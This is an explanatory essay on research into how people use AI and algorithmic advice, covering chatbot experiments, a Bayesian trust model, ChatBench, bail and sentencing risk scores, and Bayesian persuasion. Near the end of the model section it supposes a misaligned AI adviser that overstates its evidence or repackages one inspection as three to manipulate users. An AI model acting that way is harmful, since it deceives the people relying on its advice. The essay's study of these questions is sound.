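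People gained more from the right answers than they lost from the wrong ones because they would have failed most of the puzzles anyway. If the share of right answers had not affected how people responded to each one, a chatbot that was right only 36% of the time would have left their accuracy unchanged. With payment and feedback, however, the benefit disappeared. People solved 63% of puzzles with the chatbot and 64% without it, and their unaided accuracy was now higher than the chatbot's.

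Deferring makes sense, then, when the AI is more likely to be right than the person and she can't easily tell its good answers from its bad ones. The next section has a more exact version of this condition. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is not inherently irrational. Their puzzles were fairly easy to check, so the 80% follow rate looks careless. The film questions were much harder to check from memory, but someone who knew the AI's record would have done best to ignore it and often to decline to answer.

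But the researchers had made the AI unusually unreliable without telling participants, who may have responded with habits that serve them well elsewhere. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what happens when advice is wrong than of whether using AI leaves people better off. If people responded to advice as they did in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, a chatbot that was right 95% of the time would raise their accuracy from 46% to 69%.

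That projection could be wrong in either direction. People might follow a wrong answer even more readily if errors were rare, since they would have less reason to check. But the researchers picked errors that were especially hard to resist: answers that people already found tempting, film details that few remember, and falsehoods defended by a model instructed to persuade. Ordinary errors may be easier to spot, at least for someone who knows the subject. Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments and estimate that true arguments had almost no advantage over false ones among people who were 50% confident in their first answer, but an advantage of about 17 points among those who were 90% confident.

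People may also carry trust from one subject to another. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Shaw worries that someone who sees an AI do well at coding will start relying on it for questions about mental health, where its accuracy may be very different. That person would notice quickly if the code failed to run. But Jones and colleagues point out that the outcome of financial, dietary or career advice may take a long time to appear and may have many other causes.

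## When does AI advice make decisions better, and when worse?

AI advice can improve a person's decisions but still leave them less accurate than the AI's own. Suppose a woman is right 60% of the time alone and 75% of the time with advice from an AI that is right 85% of the time. The advice helped her, but she would have done better by always following it. Researchers therefore compare the accuracy of the human alone, the AI alone, and the human with the AI's advice.

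The outcome is complementarity if the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone, and automation if the AI alone is the most accurate. If the unaided person is the most accurate, the outcome is impairment, because the advice has made her decisions worse.

### The average result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI pairs did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The measure g is d with a correction for small samples.

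That second average combines two opposite results. Pairs beat both of their members when the human was better than the AI (g = 0.46), and did worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One research team found both patterns using the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

| | Human alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

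Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer over their own. The losses came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as text or an image, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19) but not significantly different from zero.

Few of those experiments involved chatbots. The same researchers have since built a self-updating meta-analysis of generative AI, in which AI agents find the papers and extract the numbers. Its October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). Human-AI pairs again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35).

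The second figure is based on only 171 results, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. The researchers also checked only small samples of the agents' work, 30 papers at each stage. Both meta-analyses pick the better of human and AI after the results are in, which slightly overstates how good that one is if its result was partly luck. Still, the two meta-analyses cover almost entirely separate sets of studies, and both found that AI usually helps people but that people usually don't get its full benefit.

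### Counting the same evidence twice

Extra information should never make a rational person's decisions worse on average, because she can ignore it. If AI advice makes someone less accurate, they must be combining it badly with what they already know. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) therefore express the benefit of advice as the value of the AI's new information minus a penalty for using it badly.

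*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), by the same six researchers, develops this idea into a model of choices between two answers. It starts by expressing evidence as log-likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a piece of evidence is if one answer is right than if the other is. In the used-car example, the AI is right about 80% of faulty cars and 80% of sound ones, so the message "faulty" is 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as likely if the car is faulty as if it is sound. The natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Logarithms are convenient because the values for independent pieces of evidence can be added, and the sign of the total shows which answer they favour.

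The human and the AI each have a capability, τ (tau), that measures how informative their evidence is. Each one's total log-likelihood ratio follows a bell curve with a mean of τ in favour of the right answer and a variance of 2τ. If both answers are equally likely at the outset, someone deciding alone is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A capability of 0 gives 50% accuracy, 1 gives 76.0% and 2 gives 84.1%.

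The overlap, λ (lambda), is the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has. Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating shared evidence as new. Suppose the car buyer has seen an inspection result that makes a fault 63% likely, and the AI says "faulty" only because it has read the same result. She should stay at 63%. If she treats the AI's verdict as a second, independent inspection, she multiplies the odds of a fault by four again and arrives at 87%.

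The last ingredient is trust, β (beta), which multiplies the weight she gives the AI's evidence. A β of 1 means that she takes the AI's evidence at face value, and a β below 1 means that she discounts it. (Kong and colleagues call this trust, although it describes behaviour rather than an attitude.)

She multiplies her own evidence by a weight w_H and the AI's by a weight w_A, adds them and picks the answer that the total favours. Her accuracy is then:

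accuracy = Φ( (w_H τ_H + w_A τ_A) / √(2 (w_H² τ_H + w_A² τ_A + 2 w_H w_A λ τ_A)) )

The numerator is how strongly her combined evidence points to the right answer on average, and the denominator is how much it varies by chance. Overlap appears only in the denominator, because errors in shared evidence reinforce each other instead of cancelling out. Someone who neglects the overlap completely uses w_H = 1 and w_A = β, however much evidence she shares with the AI. A rational person lowers the weights as the overlap grows. If she and the AI are equally capable, she gives each a weight of 1/(1 + λ).

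### An AI that adds nothing new

Suppose the human's capability is 1, the AI's is 1/3 and the overlap is complete, so the AI has a third of her information and nothing else. Alone, she is right 76.0% of the time and the AI 65.8%. A rational person would give the AI's evidence no weight and stay at 76.0%.

If she neglects the overlap and trusts the AI fully, she counts a third of her evidence twice. Her average combined evidence for the right answer rises by a third, from 1 to 1.33, but its standard deviation rises by 41%, from 1.41 to 2. Her accuracy is therefore Φ(1.33/2), or about 74.8%, which is more than a percentage point lower than without the advice.

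Some under-trust would protect her. She would still count the evidence twice, but the second count would matter less. Her accuracy would be 75.6% with β = 0.5 and 75.9% with β = 0.25.

The loss is small, even though no other AI capability would hurt her more at full overlap and full trust. Under the formula, someone who neglects the overlap and has a β of 1 or less never loses more than about 1.4 points, whatever her own capability. Larger losses require over-trust. With β = 3, the same useless AI would lower her accuracy to 71.8%. Double counting alone is therefore a poor explanation for large drops in accuracy, such as the 14-point drop that wrong answers caused in Shaw and Nave's first puzzle experiment.

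When the AI is good, under-trust can reduce accuracy much more than double counting does. Suppose an AI with a capability of 2 is right 84.1% of the time alone, and the human already has 30% of its evidence. With the AI's help, a rational person would be right 85.3% of the time. Someone who trusts the AI fully but neglects the overlap, and so double counts the shared evidence, would reach 85.0%. Someone who neglects the overlap and also uses a β of 0.25 would reach only 81.3%. Double counting accounts for 0.3 of the four points this last person loses, and under-trust for the other 3.7. Kong and colleagues use the same two-step subtraction to divide any such loss into a correlation-neglect cost and an undertrust cost.

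### When each outcome occurs

For someone who neglects the overlap completely, the outcome depends on the AI's capability, the overlap and her trust. The table shows which AI capabilities lead to each outcome when her own capability is 1.

| | Human alone is best | Pair is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap 50%, β = 1 | never | below 1.62 | above 1.62 |
| Overlap 50%, β = 0.5 | never | below 1.41 | above 1.41 |
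| Overlap 90%, β = 1 | below 0.80 | 0.80 to 1.07 | above 1.07 |
| Overlap 90%, β = 0.5 | below 0.60 | 0.60 to 1.05 | above 1.05 |

Impairment is possible only when λ is greater than 1 − β/2, so a person who gives the AI little weight is at risk only if she already knows nearly all of its evidence. As overlap increases, the range in which the pair is best shrinks from both ends. Lower trust makes impairment less likely, but it also allows a less capable AI to outperform the pair on its own.

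The model gives an exact condition for when such a person should stop weighing the advice and simply copy it. For any overlap above zero, she should copy the AI once its capability exceeds:

τ_H × (2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)) / (4βλ)

Beyond that point, her own evidence adds more noise than information because she gives it too much weight. A rational person would do at least as well by weighing the AI's evidence with her own as by copying the AI. But together they would do better than the AI alone only if she had information that it lacked. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a 2026 forecasting study of new ventures, found that combining the best human's predictions with the best model's did not improve on the model's alone.

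These thresholds assume that both answers are equally likely at the outset. If one is more likely, the impairment and automation regions can grow but not shrink. The thresholds also assume that people never get better at using advice, which is why the model implies that a sufficiently capable AI alone will always outperform a person and AI working together.

Kong and colleagues conclude that designers should withhold a weak AI's advice, show a middling AI's advice, and let a strong AI decide. They also suggest training AI systems to supply what people lack, because reducing the overlap between person and AI makes the pair more accurate even if the AI alone is no more accurate.

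### How much weight people give a chatbot

Kong and colleagues estimated trust from real behaviour using data from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), a study in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each participant chatted with either GPT-4o or a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, and earned 10 cents for each right answer. Some had to answer each question alone before they could consult the chatbot.

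The dataset covers 643 workers, but the estimates use only 2,199 answers from the 315 who answered first and whose chatbot then gave a definite answer. Their accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with the AI. The table compares the human-AI pairs with the AI alone and with a simulated rule that chooses between the human's answer and the AI's.

| | Pair | AI alone | Simulated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
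| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 88.4% | 87.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 79.5% | 78.7% | 78.1% |

GPT-4o falls in the automation region. Llama is on the boundary between complementarity and automation, because the 0.8-point difference between the human-AI pair and the AI alone could easily be chance.

The estimate of β is 0.285, so workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the rational weight. Even with this low weight, they went along with GPT-4o in 70% of the cases where their first answer differed from its answer.

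The simulated rule picks whichever answer is more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on that question. It follows GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and raises accuracy by 2.6 points. Workers would have gained slightly more, 3.3 points, by copying every GPT-4o answer. This gain directly measures how much accuracy workers lose by under-trusting an AI that is competent and has no aims of its own.

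For Llama, the rule does 1.4 points worse than the workers did. The workers could read the chatbot's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong, whereas the rule uses only how often the AI gets such a question right. The workers didn't have that information, which is a reason for caution about the estimate of β. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence using ChatBench's record of how often each model was right when Chang and colleagues put every question to it about 50 times. A worker who saw one fluent answer could not know whether the model would give it 50 times out of 50 or only 30. Some of what looks like distrust may therefore be ignorance of the AI's record. The estimate also ranges from 0.22 to 0.37 depending on how the researchers treat questions that the AI always got right or always got wrong.

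ChatBench provides less evidence about correlation neglect. The researchers' preferred estimates put the overlap at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. With β at 0.285, an AI would make people worse only if the overlap exceeded 86%, so these data cannot test the prediction that a weak AI does so. On a scale from 0 (complete neglect) to 1 (full awareness), two methods of estimating how well workers allowed for the overlap gave very different answers, 0.315 and 1, though the data do reject complete neglect. A study of radiologists provides better evidence that people double-count. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), the radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of their own information.

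### Did the pairs really do worse than GPT-4o?

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, use the same dataset but find the opposite, that people working with GPT-4o do better than GPT-4o alone. The results differ largely because the two teams measure GPT-4o's accuracy alone in different ways. Riedl and Weidmann use tests without a user, which put it at 71%, while Kong and colleagues score the answers GPT-4o gave in the chats and leave out chats in which it never committed to an answer.

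Chang and colleagues found that even when models were tested without a user, their scores changed a great deal depending on whether they had to answer with a single letter or could write out their answer. When GPT-4o could write freely, it scored higher on the mathematics questions than the people using it.

The accuracy of the answers people saw seems the more relevant baseline for someone deciding whether to copy the answer on her screen. But it somewhat overstates the AI's performance, because it excludes the 685 of 2,884 matched cases that had no definite answer to copy. It also includes any help the AI got from the user's questions.

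### Too little reliance and too much

The finding that people give AI too little weight is compatible with the experiments with faulty chatbots, in which they accepted most wrong answers. Both kinds of error appear in ChatBench. The counts that Kong and colleagues report imply that GPT-4o's users gave about 173 wrong final answers, 89 after GPT-4o had given the right answer and about 84 after it had given a wrong one. Llama's users gave 66 wrong final answers after Llama had been right and about 147 after it had been wrong.

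Users ended up wrong in 9% of the cases in which GPT-4o was right and 62% of those in which it was wrong. But GPT-4o was right nearly eight times as often as it was wrong, so users made about as many mistakes by rejecting its right answers as they made when it was wrong. Not all of the latter were due to over-reliance, since some users had made the same mistake before asking or chose a different wrong option.

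Workers also responded to the two chatbots in much the same way. Kong and colleagues compared cases that matched on whether the worker's first answer was right and whether the advice was right, and found no detectable difference between GPT-4o's users and Llama's (p = 0.92). The chatbots' accuracy accounted for about 93% of the difference in how much the two groups gained.

If people bring similar habits to every chatbot, that would explain much of the apparent contradiction between findings of too much and too little reliance. Someone who accepts most but not all of a chatbot's corrections relies too little on GPT-4o, about the right amount on Llama, and far too much on a chatbot that researchers chose because it nearly always gets the questions wrong.

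Riedl and Weidmann found a similar pattern in a second dataset, in which 1,621 people received written AI advice with explanations but could not reply. On average, these people did better than people working alone, but they did worse on every item that the AI got wrong. They achieved only 21–38% of the gain they would have made by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

### What the model leaves out

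In Kong and colleagues' model, a person gives the AI's evidence a fixed weight, whereas a chatbot's user can ask questions and challenge the answer. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that ChatBench participants improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone. Participants whose messages showed more awareness of what information the AI had and what it still needed also did better when working with the AI, but not when working alone. This is a correlation, and people who write better prompts may differ in other ways.

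The model also covers only choices between two answers, while ChatBench offered four, so Kong and colleagues do not use their accuracy formula to predict the ChatBench results. The formula would have put GPT-4o at 84% instead of 88.4%. They measure welfare only by accuracy, which ignores the time people spend checking advice and treats all mistakes as equally serious.

The model's most important assumption is that the AI reports its evidence honestly. Amin and colleagues' earlier model makes the same assumption, which they contrast with economic models in which a sender chooses what information to provide to influence the receiver. An AI that gains from a particular answer may greatly overstate its evidence. A low β could then protect the decision-maker, even if the AI is highly capable and has plenty of new information. GPT-4o's users lost 3.3 points by being cautious towards an adviser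 that had no reason to mislead them.

A misaligned adviser could also exploit people's correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues cite Levy and co-authors (2022), who show that a persuader can use it to manipulate beliefs. For instance, a car dealer's chatbot could describe one favourable inspection in three ways, and a buyer who didn't notice that it was the same inspection would be as confident as if there had been three.

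## What happens when judges and doctors receive algorithmic advice?

Most participants in the experiments so far had little to lose by following bad advice. A judge who follows bad advice can jail someone needlessly, and a doctor can miss a disease, though both have professional training to draw on. Courts provide the best field evidence, because many American judges have received algorithmic advice for years and court records include both the algorithm's recommendation and the judge's decision.

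### How a risk score reaches the judge

A risk score ranks defendants by how likely they are to do something the court wants to prevent, such as commit a new crime or miss a court date. Most scores come from a simple checklist that gives points for factors such as age and past convictions. Designers choose the points by analysing the records of earlier defendants. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of this research, found that courts rarely use more advanced machine learning to calculate these scores.

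The judge usually sees a recommendation based on the score. In Virginia, a probation officer or prosecutor fills in a set of worksheets after a conviction. The cover sheet shows the sentencing range that the state's guidelines recommend. For drug, larceny or fraud offences, it also has a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which the officer ticks if the score is low enough. A judge who wants the score itself has to look for it in the worksheets. Even then, it gives her only a ranking, not a probability of reoffending, so she can't use Bayes' rule to work out how much it should change her mind.

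### Sentencing in Virginia

In 2002, Virginia introduced a statewide algorithmic risk assessment that recommended some nonviolent offenders for diversion, hoping to keep a quarter of them out of jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that fewer than half of the defendants recommended for diversion received it. Judges could ignore the recommendation without giving written reasons, as long as they sentenced within the ordinary guidelines.

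The recommendation did have some influence. Defendants who scored just low enough for a tick were almost identical to those who narrowly missed one, but they were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

Yet the overall incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders did not change, because shorter sentences for low scorers offset longer ones for high scorers. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, even though locking up riskier people in place of safer ones should have reduced crime. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

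Part of the explanation is that the judges had aims besides preventing crime. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so young defendants get high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. A judge who rejected the advice for a 19-year-old may have accepted the risk score and still thought jail was wrong. After judges began receiving the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. In the version of their paper published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac estimate that following every recommendation would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences.

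### A randomised trial of bail advice

A randomised trial can show what judges would have done without the advice. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes one in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, the judge decided whether to require cash bail or accept a signature bond, a promise to return to court that involves no payment. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool, scores each person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge received a printout of the scores and recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit.

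The table combines counts from Imai and colleagues and from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). The counts cover the first 1,891 cases, which are the interim data that the published analyses use.

| | Judge not shown the advice | Judge shown the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Decision differed from the advice | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Signature bond despite advice for cash bail | 56.7% | 48.4% |
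| Cash bail despite advice for a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Arrested person later missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| Arrested person committed a new crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| Arrested person committed a new violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The second and third rows are shares of the cases in which the algorithm gave that advice. The judge's decisions matched the advice 75.5% of the time when she saw it and 69.9% of the time when she did not, so most of the agreement was not due to reliance on it. On balance, the advice changed about one decision in 18, or just under a fifth of those in which she would otherwise have disagreed with it. It made her harsher in some cases and more lenient in others, so the share of people facing cash bail stayed almost the same.

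It is harder to tell whether her decisions improved. If someone has to post bail, nobody learns how he would have behaved on a signature bond, so nobody can check whether the harsher decision was necessary. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it affects every study of court records.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way round part of the problem. A judge makes a mistake if she demands bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, or gives a signature bond to someone who then misbehaves. Let W be the share of all arrested people who would behave well on a signature bond. Some of them receive one, and their good behaviour is visible. The rest face bail needlessly. Therefore:

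error rate = W − (share given a signature bond who behaved well) + (share given a signature bond who misbehaved)

Nobody knows W, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups on average. W cancels out when researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's, so they can measure the change in errors without knowing the total number.

Applying the formula to the trial's counts gives a rise of 0.8 points in errors about missed court dates, a fall of 1.7 points for new crimes and a rise of 2.0 points for violent crimes. None of these changes differs significantly from zero. The margins of error are roughly five to seven points either way, so the trial is good evidence against a large improvement but could easily have missed a modest one.

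Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimate that following the algorithm in every case would have produced more errors than the judge made, at least for missed court dates and violent crimes. The algorithm erred mainly by recommending cash bail too often. It did so in 36% of cases, while the judge demanded cash bail in about 25%.

### Judges who override the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reached a much less favorable conclusion about judges. It studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, where an algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall. The Dane County judge overrode similar shares, 11% and 48%.

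Angelova and colleagues tested whether the overrides helped by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. This avoids penalising a judge just for being more lenient than the algorithm's designers.

Angelova and colleagues also had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Among defendants below a given score, the researchers measured how misconduct rose with judges' release rates, then extended the trend to a judge who would release everyone. This assumes that the trend continues, although they got similar results with several ways of extending it.

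On average, defendants released by the judges missed court or were arrested again at a rate 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than the algorithm would have achieved. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

The algorithm therefore outperformed most judges in one study and did worse than the judge in the other. The studies covered different tools and courts, but they also made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and tested how well the algorithm ranked people by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the algorithm's actual recommendations, which also reflected how much risk its designers chose to tolerate. An algorithm can rank defendants better than a judge and still give worse advice if its threshold for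 detention is too low.

Judges in the mid-Atlantic city may consider only the risk of misconduct, so that risk is a fairer standard there than in Virginia. But even there, the data cover arrests rather than crimes and can't show a judge's private reasons for overriding the algorithm.

### When a mistake against the advice costs more

Besides informing a decision-maker, a recorded recommendation can change what happens to her if she turns out to be wrong. A judge who releases a defendant against advice to detain him may face an outcry if he commits a crime, but if she follows the advice and detains him needlessly, nobody is likely to find out.

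In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model how an algorithm's recommendation can change a judge's decision. Let a be the loss from detaining someone who would have behaved well, and b the loss from releasing someone who misbehaves. If the defendant misbehaves with probability p, the expected loss is pb from release and (1 − p)a from detention, so the judge should release him if p is no higher than a/(a + b). If the algorithm recommended detention and a release that goes wrong then carries an extra loss d for the judge, her threshold falls to a/(a + b + d).

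For example, suppose a judge thinks a bad release is twice as harmful as a needless detention, so a = 1 and b = 2. She should release anyone whose risk of misbehaving is at most one third. She has 100 defendants who, as far as she can tell, each have a 20% risk. The algorithm recommends detaining 12 of the 20 who would misbehave and 28 of the 80 who would not. By Bayes' rule, the risk for a defendant it recommends detaining is 12/40, or 30%.

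Her estimate of his risk, 0.3, is still below one third, so she would release him if she cared only about the consequences for him and the public. The expected loss is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 from release and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 from detention. But if criticism or damage to her career adds 1 to the loss from a bad release against the advice, the expected loss from release rises to 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, and she detains him even though her estimate of his risk is the same.

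The advice has made the judge's decisions worse, even though it is informative and she interprets it correctly. Without it, she would release all 100 defendants and 20 would misbehave, so the total harm to the public and the defendants would be 20 × 2 = 40. With it, she detains 40 people, 28 of them needlessly, and 8 of the 60 she releases misbehave, so the total harm is 28 + 8 × 2 = 44. The advice does harm here because of her incentives, whereas in the model of overlapping evidence, advice left a person worse off only if they misused it.

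McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm should recommend detention less often, or give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. If it gave none for these 100 defendants, the judge would release them all and the cost would go back to 40.

Evidence from courts fits the idea that advice changes incentives, though none of it measures d directly. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. Albright interprets this as judges feeling less exposed to blame for a mistake if the algorithm had recommended the same decision. In the example above, if a recommendation to release reduced the judge's penalty for a bad release from 2 to 1.5, she would tolerate a risk of up to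 40%.

Virginia's separate score for sex offenders may have given judges the same kind of protection. Under the state's guidelines, a high score allowed longer sentences and a low score changed nothing, yet sentences fell on average after the score was introduced. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended, so a low score may have made leniency safer for them.

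*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They went back to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. The algorithm had not become more accurate, so the judges were most likely responding to voters' attention. But some of them might have become harsher before an election even without an algorithm.

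Fear of blame clearly has limits, because judges in the mid-Atlantic city still rejected more than half of all advice to detain.

### Advice to doctors

Doctors face similar incentives. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a doctor may annoy an insurer by ordering an unnecessary test, but may face a malpractice suit after skipping a recommended test and missing a disease. An algorithm that recommends testing could therefore lead to too many tests even if doctors understand exactly how accurate it is.

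Accurate predictions don't necessarily help doctors much either. Angelova and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and co-authors (2023) in which AI predictions did not make radiologists more likely to reach the right decision on average, unless they also received contextual information. Under-trust and double counting, the two mistakes described in the previous section, could both contribute to this.

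Ordinary medical guidelines, like algorithms, give doctors a standard recommendation to follow or reject. Research suggests that doctors show both good and bad judgement when they depart from these guidelines. Angelova and colleagues cite Abaluck and co-authors (2021), who studied patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and found that measurable differences in how patients responded to treatment did not justify most departures. But Finkelstein and co-authors (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other people do, perhaps because they know when an exception makes sense.

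### Does expertise protect people from bad advice?

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the suggestion was right.

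In the easier rounds with AI advice, members of the public switched to a wrong answer from the AI 9.0% of the time, and cadets did so 3.9% of the time. In the subset of these rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 18% and 8% after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected the AI's right answers in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that people were more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. Their method does not support that conclusion, because it counts people as following advice only if they switched answers. Someone who had the right answer from the start and kept it is therefore counted as rejecting the AI's advice.

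Cadets paid more attention than the public to signs of the adviser's competence. They switched in 8.5% of rounds if the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested and 4.6% if it was still in testing, while the public made almost no distinction (11.7% and 11.4%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group (6.5% and 6.1% for cadets, 12.1% and 11.1% for the public).

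These results are encouraging, but they do not show that military training protects people from accepting wrong AI suggestions. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task, answering 77% of practice questions correctly, compared with 52% for the public. People who can identify an aircraft themselves have less reason to accept a wrong suggestion, and the adjustment for practice scores may not fully remove that advantage.

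The 10% of bail judges who beat the algorithm had about as many years on the job as the others and overrode it about as often, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The weaker judges put too much weight on facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also became stricter after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. A graph in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), NBER's summary of the study, shows their release rate falling by about 12 percentage points.

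Both groups of judges used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way but differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail, none of which the algorithm considered.

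## How can an adviser who never lies steer a rational person?

The judges in these studies often misread evidence, but whoever decides what evidence to collect can influence even a judge who never does. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, showed this with the example of a prosecutor who must report everything he finds and a judge who knows that he wants a conviction. By choosing the right investigation, he gets her to convict twice as many defendants as are guilty. Economists now use the paper's title for the model, in which an adviser commits to a signalling scheme known to a rational decision-maker.

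### The prosecutor's investigation

The judge wants the right verdict and considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants like this one are guilty.

The prosecutor decides which forensic tests to order, whom to subpoena and what to ask an expert witness. The judge sees these choices, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the full result. He therefore can't lie or hide anything, but he can decide how revealing the investigation will be.

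If he investigates nothing, she acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. If he investigates perfectly, she convicts the 30% who are guilty and is always right. His best choice is an investigation that always reports "guilty" when the defendant is guilty, and also reports "guilty" with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Guilty defendants | Innocent defendants | Total |
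|---|---|---|---|
| The report is "guilty" | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| The report is "innocent" | 0 | 40 | 40 |

After a "guilty" report, the probability of guilt is 30/60, or 50%, which is just enough for a conviction. After an "innocent" report, it is zero. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows only 30% are guilty.

She decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones. She would get the same number right with no investigation. The prosecutor has replaced 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions, which she considers equally bad. His evidence is therefore of no value to her, even though it is truthful and she interprets it perfectly.

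At exactly 50% she is indifferent between the two verdicts, and in the model she then chooses the one the prosecutor wants. This tie-breaking assumption barely affects the result. If the investigation wrongly flagged 29 innocent people instead of 30, the probability of guilt after a "guilty" report would be 30/59, and she would prefer to convict. The prosecutor would get 59 convictions instead of 60, and she would be right 71 times.

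The scheme works because the judge would acquit by default, so the prosecutor loses nothing when a report points to innocence. He can therefore make "innocent" reports completely reliable, which leaves "guilty" reports just credible enough for her to convict. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this pattern is general. When the decision-maker takes the action the adviser likes least, she is certain that it is the right one. When the advice leaves her uncertain, she is indifferent between two actions, except in some contrived cases.

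### Choosing what she will believe

The judge's posterior is 50% with probability 0.6 and zero with probability 0.4, which averages to her prior of 30%. As the used-car example showed, a rational person's posteriors must always average to her prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a spread of posteriors that meets this condition "Bayes plausible", and they prove that it is the only limit on the adviser. For any such spread, a signalling scheme exists that produces it. The recipe is Bayes' rule in reverse:

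P(message | state) = P(message) × P(state | message) / P(state)

For a "guilty" report about an innocent defendant, this gives 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 3/7.

The adviser can therefore work out which spread of beliefs suits him best before he considers messages. He can do this with a graph of his payoff against the decision-maker's belief. The prosecutor's graph is a step, because his payoff is 0 if the judge puts the probability of guilt below 50% and 1 otherwise. To find his average payoff from splitting her belief between two values, he draws a straight line between the corresponding points on the graph and reads off its height at the prior. The line between the points for beliefs of 0% and 50% has a height of 0.6 at the prior of 30%, which is the conviction rate.

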